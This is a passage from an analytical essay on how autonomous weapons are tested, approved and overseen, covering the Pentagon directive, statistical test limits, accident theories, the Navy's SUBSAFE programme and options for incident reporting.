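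Patriot appears to fit the exemption for defending bases, so a new system much like the one that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 could enter service without the senior review. The usual reason for letting such weapons fire by themselves is that an incoming missile leaves no time for a person to decide. That is a good reason for autonomy in combat, but it doesn't justify skipping a review that takes place long before, when officials have plenty of time. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and a legal review.

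The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgency or require the waiver to expire. Congress has since added a check by enacting a provision on notifying it of waivers, which AGORA lists under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

The directive does not cover mines, or software that is not part of a weapon system. It may therefore not apply to a program at headquarters that analyses intelligence and proposes targets, although that program's mistakes could send many weapons to the wrong place. NOTUS reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It is unclear whether AI contributed, but testing the weapon itself would not have revealed the error.

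### How MIL-STD-882E grades software

The directive tells developers to follow MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 general standard for system safety. Aircraft developers choose a software level mainly by how severe a failure would be, but MIL-STD-882E combines severity and the software's degree of control into an index from 1 (the most demanding) to 5.

| What the software does | Catastrophic harm | Critical harm | Marginal harm | Negligible harm |
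|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls hardware, with no chance to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Controls hardware, with time for an independent safeguard to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Issues commands that a person or another system must complete | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Supplies information that helps an operator decide | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A single death counts as catastrophic. At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it thoroughly for safety. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can skip the design analysis as well. At index 4 they only need to run safety tests.

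Suppose a recognition program sometimes mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. In a drone that attacks by itself, the program gets index 1. If an operator has to approve each attack, it may get index 2, and if it only adds information to a screen at headquarters, perhaps index 3. The program makes the same mistakes in all three cases, but the standard requires less analysis as people become more involved. This is reasonable only if those people catch the mistakes, which people in the automation-bias experiments often failed to do. When Boeing rated MCAS, it similarly assumed that pilots would correct the system's errors.

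For a learned component, index 1 is also less demanding than it sounds, because analysing the code reveals little about a neural network's mistakes.

If developers leave some of the required work undone, the standard assigns the software a level of risk, which an official can accept. For software at index 1 the risk is "high", and only the service's head of acquisition can accept it, with the agreement of a representative of the users. This makes an official answerable for the decision, but that official belongs to the organisation that wants the weapon.

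### Thirty firings or 30,000 trials

Suppose testers fire a new weapon 30 times on a range where civilian vehicles are parked among the targets, and it never attacks a civilian vehicle. By the 3/*n* rule used for aircraft software, they can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 10 per cent. A weapon that attacked a civilian vehicle once in every 20 firings, on average, would have a 21 per cent chance of passing the same test, since 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

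To show that a weapon's error rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 representative trials without a mistake. At 20 trials a day, this would take four years. If the weapon made one mistake, they would need about 47,000 trials.

Even a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking a harmless vehicle may be too high. At that rate, 1,000 drones that each pass 50 harmless vehicles will make five mistaken attacks on average.

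Testers can save money by removing the warhead and recording what the drone would have attacked. They could then collect 30,000 passes over parked vehicles fairly quickly. But if they used only 100 different vehicles, they would learn much less about other vehicles than about those 100. For estimating the share of vehicles the software gets wrong, they would have closer to 100 trials than 30,000. Even if the software made no errors, the upper limit on that share would be about 3 per cent.

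The Pentagon's general test policies have gaps too. A December 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that two engineering policies "do not describe specific processes" for applying leading practices to testing, according to the article *Pentagon Must Boost Testing*.

### What simulation can and cannot add

A computer can run 30,000 simulated attacks overnight. It can vary the light, the weather and the angle of approach, and repeat a near miss hundreds of times with small changes. Developers will find many faults this way that they would have missed in 30 live firings.

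But the 3/*n* rule then gives a limit on the error rate only in the simulated world. Suppose 2 per cent of real encounters involve something the simulation leaves out, such as mud over a vehicle's markings, and the weapon makes a mistake in 5 per cent of those. The overall error rate is at least 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. This is ten times the limit the simulation seemed to establish, and running the simulation for longer would not reveal the problem.

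Testers can use live trials to check the simulation, by predicting what the weapon will do in each flight and comparing the prediction with the result. If 30 predictions all come true, by the same rule the simulation could still be wrong in up to 10 per cent of cases. Live trials are probably best used for the conditions that engineers least trust the simulation to reproduce, such as smoke or heavy jamming.

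### An opponent who adapts

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble actual use. An enemy will try to make sure they do not.

Suppose a weapon passes 30,000 trials without an error. The enemy then discovers that a certain pattern of tarpaulin makes the software mistake a civilian lorry for a missile launcher half the time. If one lorry in ten is under such a tarpaulin, the weapon will misidentify 5 per cent of lorries, 500 times the rate that the trials appeared to rule out. Snow also confuses software, but an enemy, unlike the weather, will repeat whatever causes errors.

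An enemy might manipulate an autonomous weapon to waste its ammunition or to cause an outrage. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating weapons the Pentagon had fielded in haste. Adversaries would have a reason to try, because an incident could lead an ally to withdraw American access to bases or airspace.

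The directive requires testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". One way to do this is to give a team of engineers several of the weapons and a month to find ways of fooling them. Developers then have some idea of how hard the weapon is to fool and what to correct first, but the test does not produce an error rate. A real enemy may have much longer than a month, and may also have captured weapons to study. Ukrainian investigators, for example, have examined the software of unexploded Russian drones.

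The Department also requires testers to confirm, before a weapon enters service, that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

### Frequent updates and old evidence

Quick reprogramming helps against new decoys, but it weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If developers update a drone every two weeks and testers run 20 trials a day, each version gets 280 trials. Even if a version makes no mistakes in those trials, testers can't show that its error rate is below about 1 per cent.

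Testers can reuse some of the old evidence by running each new version on recordings from previous trials. This takes minutes and may reveal that an update has broken something. The recordings are less useful if developers have also used them to train the software, and they do not include the enemy's latest decoys. They also do not show what the camera would have seen if the new version had steered the drone somewhere else.

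Developers can also keep the most important safeguards, such as the fuze and the monitor that enforces the permitted area, separate from the recognition software. If an update cannot alter those parts, the old tests of them still count.

New Pentagon software rules took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety. This is sensible for ordinary code, but retraining a classifier may change millions of numbers without changing a line of code, and a reviewer can learn little by reading the numbers.

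### Who can refuse a weapon

| | Airliner in the United States | American autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirements? | The FAA, after public comment | The Department of Defense |
| Who checks the evidence? | The FAA, and company employees who act for it | Officials and testers within the Department |
| Who can refuse? | The FAA, and foreign regulators for their own airspace | The Department's senior officials; Congress can withhold money |
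| What does the public see? | The rules, and usually a detailed report after a fatal accident | The directive, but generally not decisions on particular weapons |

An outside authority can fail, as the FAA did in supervising Boeing, but China and the European Union were still able to ground the 737 MAX before the FAA did. No foreign regulator can ground an American weapon, and the working group that advises the Pentagon's reviewers consists entirely of federal employees and serving members of the armed forces.

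Congress could refuse to pay for an unsafe weapon, but it needs information to judge whether a weapon is safe. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report that found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review in the policy's first seven years. That might mean nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or that the Pentagon had kept the reviews secret. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under the new version of the policy, a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon. The Pentagon has good military reasons for secrecy, since a published list of a weapon's failures would help an enemy cause them. But it could still publish how many weapons it has reviewed and how many it has rejected.

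The most independent checker inside the Pentagon is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983. The director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. Under the directive, the office sets standards for realistic testing and for collecting data once a weapon is in use. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46, though its duties under the directive stayed the same. He argued that the office duplicated other work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. But some duplication is useful in a safety check, as with the separate sensors in a reactor's protection system.

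A second GAO report, from October 2026, suggests that the other checks are also weak. Auditors surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after it entered service, and officials from four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The division that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Not all the projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage, so the survey does not show that untested weapons are in use.

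Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to impose a limit from outside the government. Early in 2026 it rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions". The Pentagon has a serious argument that an army cannot rely on a weapon if the supplier may switch it off during a war. A supplier is also a poor substitute for a regulator, because it has its own commercial interests and is not held to any public standard.

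### The British alternative

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its rules for dependable AI, in November 2024. JSP 936 applies to AI throughout the armed forces, so it covers the headquarters program that proposes targets, which the American directive may miss because it focuses on weapons. The rules cover planning, development, testing and use. Each main defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks as well as safety and security.

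British military safety practice also relies on a safety case, a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. If a drone's safety depended on the operator noticing nine out of ten wrong targets, for example, the developers would have to write that down, and a reviewer could then ask where the figure came from.

But the ministry sets these rules for itself, and no civilian regulator can refuse one of its weapons. The rules also don't limit how often a weapon may engage the wrong target. Britain's rules have the advantage of covering more than the American ones, but the two countries have about the same level of independent oversight.

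### Where the American rules stand in late 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force. On 5 June, Trump ordered an update to the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also requires a review every year. CSIS points out that this puts the directive on a fixed review cycle for the first time.

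The update was due by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, and it is unclear whether it missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. The January 2023 directive is therefore the latest public version.

NSPM-11 gives some idea of what the update should contain. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI rigorously and make it reliable and controllable, though it gives no error rates. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A drone beyond radio contact would probably not meet that definition unless setting its limits before launch counts as control. The memorandum also sets an early October deadline for standard AI testing methods and asks for plans for an AI test range. Either the methods or the range could improve safety more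 than new wording in the directive.

The Senate's defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, NOTUS reported in June. The Pentagon would have to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests. The bill would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not define. *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reports that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October. The reporting rules may matter most, because they would give people outside the Pentagon evidence they do not have now. A law would also be harder to change than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite every year.

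On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a team called Project Agincourt is to have it partly operating by 1 October 2027, and that a new command must be authorised by statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), thinks the president can create it under existing law, though Congress may have to grant its special budget and purchasing powers.

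Greenberg Traurig also notes that the office leading the project can influence testing priorities. That office's main task is to get drones into service quickly, so it will have reason to favour short tests. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors. Congress split the two functions in 1974.

### The case for speed

Supporters of faster approval argue that waiting also kills people, because soldiers who have no defence against drones remain in danger while a new weapon is tested. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said when he announced the command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. By the same article's estimate, drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

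Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September on counter-drone weapons sets rules based on this argument. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the Pentagon's announcement. They may give interim approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

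Counting delay as a risk is right in principle. Suppose a gun that shoots down drones would save two soldiers a month, and six more months of testing would reveal a fault that would otherwise kill five people. Waiting would save those five, but 12 soldiers would die in the meantime. If the fault would kill 50, waiting would be the better choice. But nobody knows before the test how many people a fault would kill. The two risks may also fall on different people, since delay endangers soldiers and the people a weapon hits by mistake are often civilians.

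The announcement requires officials to sign an explanation when they refuse approval but lists no such requirement for approvals, so a busy official has a reason to approve. In civil aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer has to show that its aircraft is safe. Requiring a signed explanation for either decision would be a simple correction.

The argument for speed is strongest for weapons that defend soldiers against attacks already under way. It is weaker for a drone that searches roads for targets, particularly if piloted drones can do the same job. Testing may also not be the main cause of delay. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon struggles to deliver technology quickly, but its subtitle suggests that requiring mature technologies could help. A programme that starts with recognition software that already works should spend less time fixing it later.

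Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders don't want weapons that miss or hit their own side. Even so, the Army left known faults in the Patriot uncorrected before 2003. Horowitz also thinks Congress should write human decision-making about the use of force into law.

### Geneva, November 2026

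An international agreement could set requirements that no defence ministry can waive for itself. From 16 to 21 November 2026, countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits some mines, met in Geneva to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 wanted binding rules quickly, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year and a ban on using such weapons against people.

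Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that draws on several news organisations, reports that the chairman, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, had proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol. The United States preferred five more years of expert talks towards a non-binding document. After an all-night session, the conference agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an instrument, a word chosen because some countries rejected "negotiate". The text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

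An agreement could be useful without specifying an error rate if it required governments to test weapons against decoys, retest them after updates and report accidents. Even a non-binding text might give legislators a standard for questioning their own armed forces. But countries must adopt it by consensus, so any one of the convention's 128 members can block it. In November, Russia's procedural objections caused some formal sessions to be cancelled.

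## Can armed forces match the civil safety record?

Whatever governments agree in Geneva, armed forces will still have to operate autonomous weapons safely. Airlines show that people can run dangerous machines with very few disasters. Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about whether a well-run organisation can do this with any dangerous machine, or whether some machines will cause disasters whoever runs them.

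### Two theories of accidents

Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory, which concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, after Three Mile Island. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex, but a problem in one department seldom harms the others. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how it can fail. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have designed out. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are inherent in the system, not that they are frequent.

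Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) mentions the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium added as an extra safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt. Better management has limits too. People on the spot need freedom to deal with surprises in a complex system, but tight coupling requires central control, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both.

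AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019) recounts how Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that ran high-risk systems with very low error rates, which they called high-reliability organisations. Their examples included aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. With Karl Weick and others, they described common features such as constant training, backups, close attention to small errors, and leaders who gave safety a high priority. These organisations also let junior people make urgent decisions. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can halt flight operations on seeing a hazard.

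Dulac and colleagues think both theories are flawed. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers removed the tight coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. This example supports Perrow more than it refutes him. The researchers who studied carriers also did so in peacetime, when a captain can postpone landings in bad weather. But Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only redundancy as an engineering remedy. Designers can also simplify a system, loosen its coupling or limit the harm from an accident. Lifeboats, for example, limit the harm from a sinking without requiring shipbuilders to predict its cause.

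### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He studied American nuclear forces, which had money, discipline and many backups, and had never started a nuclear war by accident. They should have been a good case for the optimists, but Sagan found many near-accidents.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he mistook for an intruder, and raised a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them on the runway.

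In another case, the Air Force kept a B-52 flying near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, as a backup. If the base fell silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked or had only lost communications. In January 1968 a B-52 on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with hydrogen bombs on board. Had it hit the base, the crash could have knocked out the radar and its backup at the same moment, and commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

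Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also doubted that organisations learn well from such events. His comparison of the theories, which UNIDIR reprints, lists denial of responsibility, faulty reporting and rewritten history among the obstacles to learning.

An optimist can reply that somebody or something stopped each near-accident from becoming an accident. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* counts the same history as a success, since no nuclear weapon had detonated accidentally in 60 years. By the 3/*n* rule, though, 60 years without a detonation show only that the chance of one was probably below 5 per cent a year. Looking at what stopped each near-accident is more informative. A barrier that worked as designed is much stronger evidence for the optimist than an officer who happened to reach the runway in time.

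### Why autonomous weapons may fit Perrow's description

UNIDIR's 2016 paper argues that at least some autonomous weapons will probably be complex and tightly coupled, or belong to larger systems that are. Operators do not fully understand the logic of components built by machine learning. The weapon may also be out of contact, so they cannot see a problem developing. UNIDIR doubts that a careful culture among operators can make up for this when the weapon operates mostly away from them. The paper cites a 2014 talk by UNIDIR researcher John Borrie on catastrophic accidents in complex systems and what they imply for human control of weapons.

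The paper also points out that safety competes with other military aims. A commander may prefer radio silence to a link that would let an operator watch the weapon and stop it. Engineers want a weapon to behave predictably, but predictable behaviour is easier for an enemy to counter.

Scharre reaches a similar conclusion and emphasises the enemy. Everyone at a nuclear plant is trying to make it work safely, whereas militaries with opposing fleets of autonomous weapons would hide their algorithms from each other and look for weaknesses to exploit. He compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Investigators still dispute the causes, but automated trading programs at least made the fall worse. American regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price drops too fast, and more than 1,000 tripped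 on one day in August 2015. Scharre points out that nobody could impose such a pause on two armies.

Scharre also argues that rare failures become almost inevitable with enough use. If each operation has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident in 10,000 operations is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The argument is correct, but it also applies to airliners, and people still fly. What matters is how often accidents happen and how bad they are.

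Large fleets resemble Perrow's systems more than single weapons do. A drone that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher has a faulty component, and testers can look for that fault without any theory of complex systems. A thousand drones that pass targets to each other while an enemy's drones react to them are more like the stock market during the 2010 flash crash. Perrow listed radical redesign as an alternative to living with a system's risk or shutting it down. Designers could loosen the coupling in a fleet by making each drone confirm a target for itself, or by adding a delay before the fleet acts on shared data. But armies buy autonomy partly for its speed, so they will be reluctant to add delays.

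### SUBSAFE: what the US Navy did after Thresher

The best military evidence against Perrow's pessimism comes from submarines. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably burst and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to empty the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

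One failure led quickly to another, much as Perrow would expect, but the Navy also had a warning. At Thresher's last overhaul, workers tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints and found 14 per cent of those tested substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints in the submarine were substandard.

Within two months the Navy created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It certifies only that a submarine will keep water out and can recover if it floods. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. Certification covers design, materials, fabrication and testing. Workers must sign records of what they did, and the Navy will not certify a submarine without these records, however good the work. NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023), from the Navy command that runs SUBSAFE, explains that the records can trace a piece of metal back to the mine. When technicians open a certified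 system for repairs, they have to document how they restored it.

Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea, its programme manager presents the evidence for certifying it to a senior official. Because the manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a representative of the engineers who set the technical requirements and another from the safety office must also be present and agree. Any of the three can stop the certification until a problem is resolved. A second review follows the sea trials. The Navy also audits shipyards, contractors and its own headquarters.

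Between 1915 and 1963 the United States lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It has since lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board and did not have SUBSAFE certification. NAVSEA reported the same record in 2023. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 submarines between 1963 and 2023.

This comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the earlier losses involved much more primitive vessels, and better technology would probably have prevented some sinkings even without the program. Thresher was the first nuclear submarine lost at sea, so only one was lost before SUBSAFE. Still, 60 years without losing a certified submarine is hard to attribute to luck.

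The programme's problems in the 1980s are also useful evidence. The Navy ordered a review in 1984 and set up an independent safety office the next year. Its auditors found defects, and a group of senior experts concluded that past success had made people complacent. Staff had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy tightened the programme, partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Engineering a Safer World* lists this deliberate effort to detect and fight complacency among SUBSAFE's main features. Sagan's work suggests that an organisation would hide such a decline, but the Navy found this one itself, without losing another submarine.

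SUBSAFE also avoids a weakness that *Machine Failing* finds in both theories: they concentrate on how people run a system after the armed forces have fielded it. The Navy writes SUBSAFE's requirements into the contracts for design and construction. No civilian regulator is involved, but the engineers and safety office are not responsible for the schedule. The Pentagon's approval process for autonomous weapons is also internal to the Department, but there is much less public evidence that anyone in it can say no.

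### A few submarines and thousands of drones

A submarine's crew die if the hull fails, and its designers and senior managers often go along on sea trials. The programme's staff must also attend training every year, where they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Nobody is on board a drone, and the people most at risk from its mistakes may be civilians on the other side, so it would be harder to make a drone factory's workers feel personally at risk.

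Submarines also serve for decades, so keeping a file on every weld makes sense, whereas an attack drone may fly only once. The number of drones is a smaller obstacle than it looks, though. If an inspection took an hour, about 60 full-time inspectors could check 10,000 drones a month. An army could also inspect a sample and approve one version of the software for every drone that runs it, but a new version may replace it two weeks later.

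People who work on submarines can also know their machines better. La Porte and a colleague, quoted by Dulac and colleagues, describe high-reliability organisations as working with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". An engineer can calculate the pressure on a pipe joint at a given depth and find out whether the joint will hold, but nobody can predict as reliably which pictures a classifier will get wrong.

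War may also weaken the organisation itself. The Navy can keep an uncertified submarine in port, but a commander who is short of weapons will be tempted to use whatever has arrived, certified or not. Dulac and colleagues cite the Vincennes shoot-down as a sign that combat affects even a navy with a good peacetime record, though they found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war.

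An army could therefore apply the SUBSAFE method to a drone's fuze, its boundary monitor and the equipment that receives an abort order. Engineers can specify what these parts must physically do, and the parts need not change with each software update. The method is much less suited to target recognition.

### How civil industries learn

In December 1974 an airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report such events to a confidential system that NASA runs for the FAA. NASA's staff remove the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within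 ten days.

Reactor operators inspect each other. After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. The grades are confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn them, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

After a crash, independent investigators take over. The NTSB cannot write regulations or fine anyone, so when it criticises the FAA's rules it is not judging its own work. International rules also let the country that built an aircraft take part in the inquiry, which is why American investigators worked on the Lion Air crash in Indonesia. The final report is normally public, so airlines elsewhere can learn from it.

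Airlines also had a commercial reason to improve safety, because frightened passengers could stay at home. The MIT Energy Initiative says there were 18 airliner crashes in 1955 and only 20 per cent of the public was willing to fly. Villagers in a drone's search area have no such influence over its manufacturer.

### Secrecy, rivals and victims who cannot report

Secrecy need not prevent confidential reporting, because an armed force could run a reporting system on a classified network, provided that the people who read the reports are outside the reporter's chain of command. This might have helped on USS Gettysburg, where nobody had properly reported the faulty identification friend or foe (IFF) system. Secrecy is a bigger problem for public reports. An investigation board with security clearances could see everything and publish the causes while withholding details an enemy could use, but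 readers would have to trust its decisions about what to leave out.

Peer inspection requires organisations that benefit from each other's safety. Reactor operators do, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. After Chernobyl, Soviet and Western operators joined the same international association. Allied armies could inspect each other in a similar way, but enemies have less reason to, because an army usually gains when its opponent's weapons fail.

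Rivals share an interest in avoiding accidents that could start a war. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships, and their navies met regularly to discuss breaches. Such arrangements work less well in a crisis. In September 1983 Soviet satellites detected sunlight on clouds, and the warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve more missiles and reported a malfunction. Scharre notes that Soviet leaders could have telephoned Washington, but they would have had little reason to believe the answer.

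The hardest problem is that many victims cannot report what happened. A pilot who nearly hits a hill usually finds out, but a farmer whose lorry a drone examined and almost attacked never will, and neither will the operator if the drone sent back no video. Even after a death, each side may hold only part of the evidence. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators had the wreckage, while the Russians knew what orders they had given.

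This can distort what an army learns. Suppose its weapons make 100 mistaken attacks, ten on its own troops and 90 on civilians, and it hears about all ten on its troops but only nine of the 90 on civilians. Its records will show 19 mistakes, more than half of them involving its own side. Its engineers could then spend most of their time on better IFF while most of the mistaken attacks, those on civilians, continued. To correct this, an army would have to accept reports from hospitals, journalists, aid groups and the enemy's own officials, and check them even when they might be propaganda.

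### The case that human error is the larger danger

CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, objects that critics compare autonomous weapons with a perfect human soldier. It found that about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from mistaken identity. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper shot a farmer in a ditch. During the main fighting in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties. CNA concludes that requiring a person to pull the trigger would not eliminate such mistakes.

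CNA recommends controlling the whole process of choosing targets. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan studied the normal pattern of civilian life in an area before they attacked, which left them fewer judgements to make in the last few seconds. The available data suggested that civilian casualties fell without any apparent loss of military effectiveness. CNA also wants armed forces to start using autonomy in easier settings, such as under water, where civilians are rare.

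Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, another CNA report, goes further and argues that common fears, including poor discrimination between soldiers and civilians, carry little operational risk. In his view, some critics misjudge the technology, and others forget that a weapon is one part of a longer process with other safeguards. He compares these critics to the head of BP, who made employees put lids on their coffee cups three years before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Lewis is more concerned about neglected problems such as weak testing and poor training, and about AI making it harder to see why somebody chose a target.

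The Afghan evidence supports CNA's claim that people make many mistakes, and it shows that an army can learn during a war. It does not show that machines would make fewer mistakes. Half of the casualties came from mistaken identity, but that figure leaves out how often soldiers identified people correctly, and nobody ran a classifier on the same scenes. Lewis's reassurance is also dated. He wrote when autonomous attacks on vehicles among civilians were mostly hypothetical, and Ukrainian investigators now attribute three civilian deaths to a drone that chose its own target. The other safeguards he relies on could also weaken if an army adopts autonomy to shorten the process.

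CNA proposes comparing how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong target. This is fair, but the error rate alone is not enough. If piloted drones make 1,000 attacks and 1 per cent are on the wrong target, there are ten mistakes. If autonomous drones have half that error rate but are so cheap that an army makes 5,000 attacks, there are 25. A comparison should also include the worst single operation, because identical weapons can all make the same mistake at once.

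### What data would test the claims

Suppose the true error rates are 1 per cent for people and 0.5 per cent for machines. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of attacks needed in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. This gives about 4,700 attacks by people and 4,700 by machines. If one software flaw causes many of the machines' errors, the study would need more operations, because those errors are not independent.

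The drone war in Ukraine is large enough to supply such numbers, but somebody would have to establish what each drone hit. The attacks would also have to be comparable. Autonomous drones would look safer than they are if commanders sent them only to trenches with no civilians nearby and left the villages to human pilots. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing trained operators and the software the same recorded scenes, with added decoys that neither had seen. This would measure recognition well, but it would not cover the effects of fear and jamming or the rest of the targeting process.

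A log of accidents and near-accidents could also help test Perrow's view against the optimists'. For each event, investigators would record whether the organisation already knew of the fault. In the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, a known fault led to the loss of the Tornado, and an unforeseen interaction apparently led to the loss of the F/A-18. If most accidents repeat known faults, armies could prevent them by working more like the submarine programme. If new kinds of interaction keep causing accidents after the known faults are fixed, Perrow's case is stronger, and armies would do better to simplify the weapons or keep them away from people.
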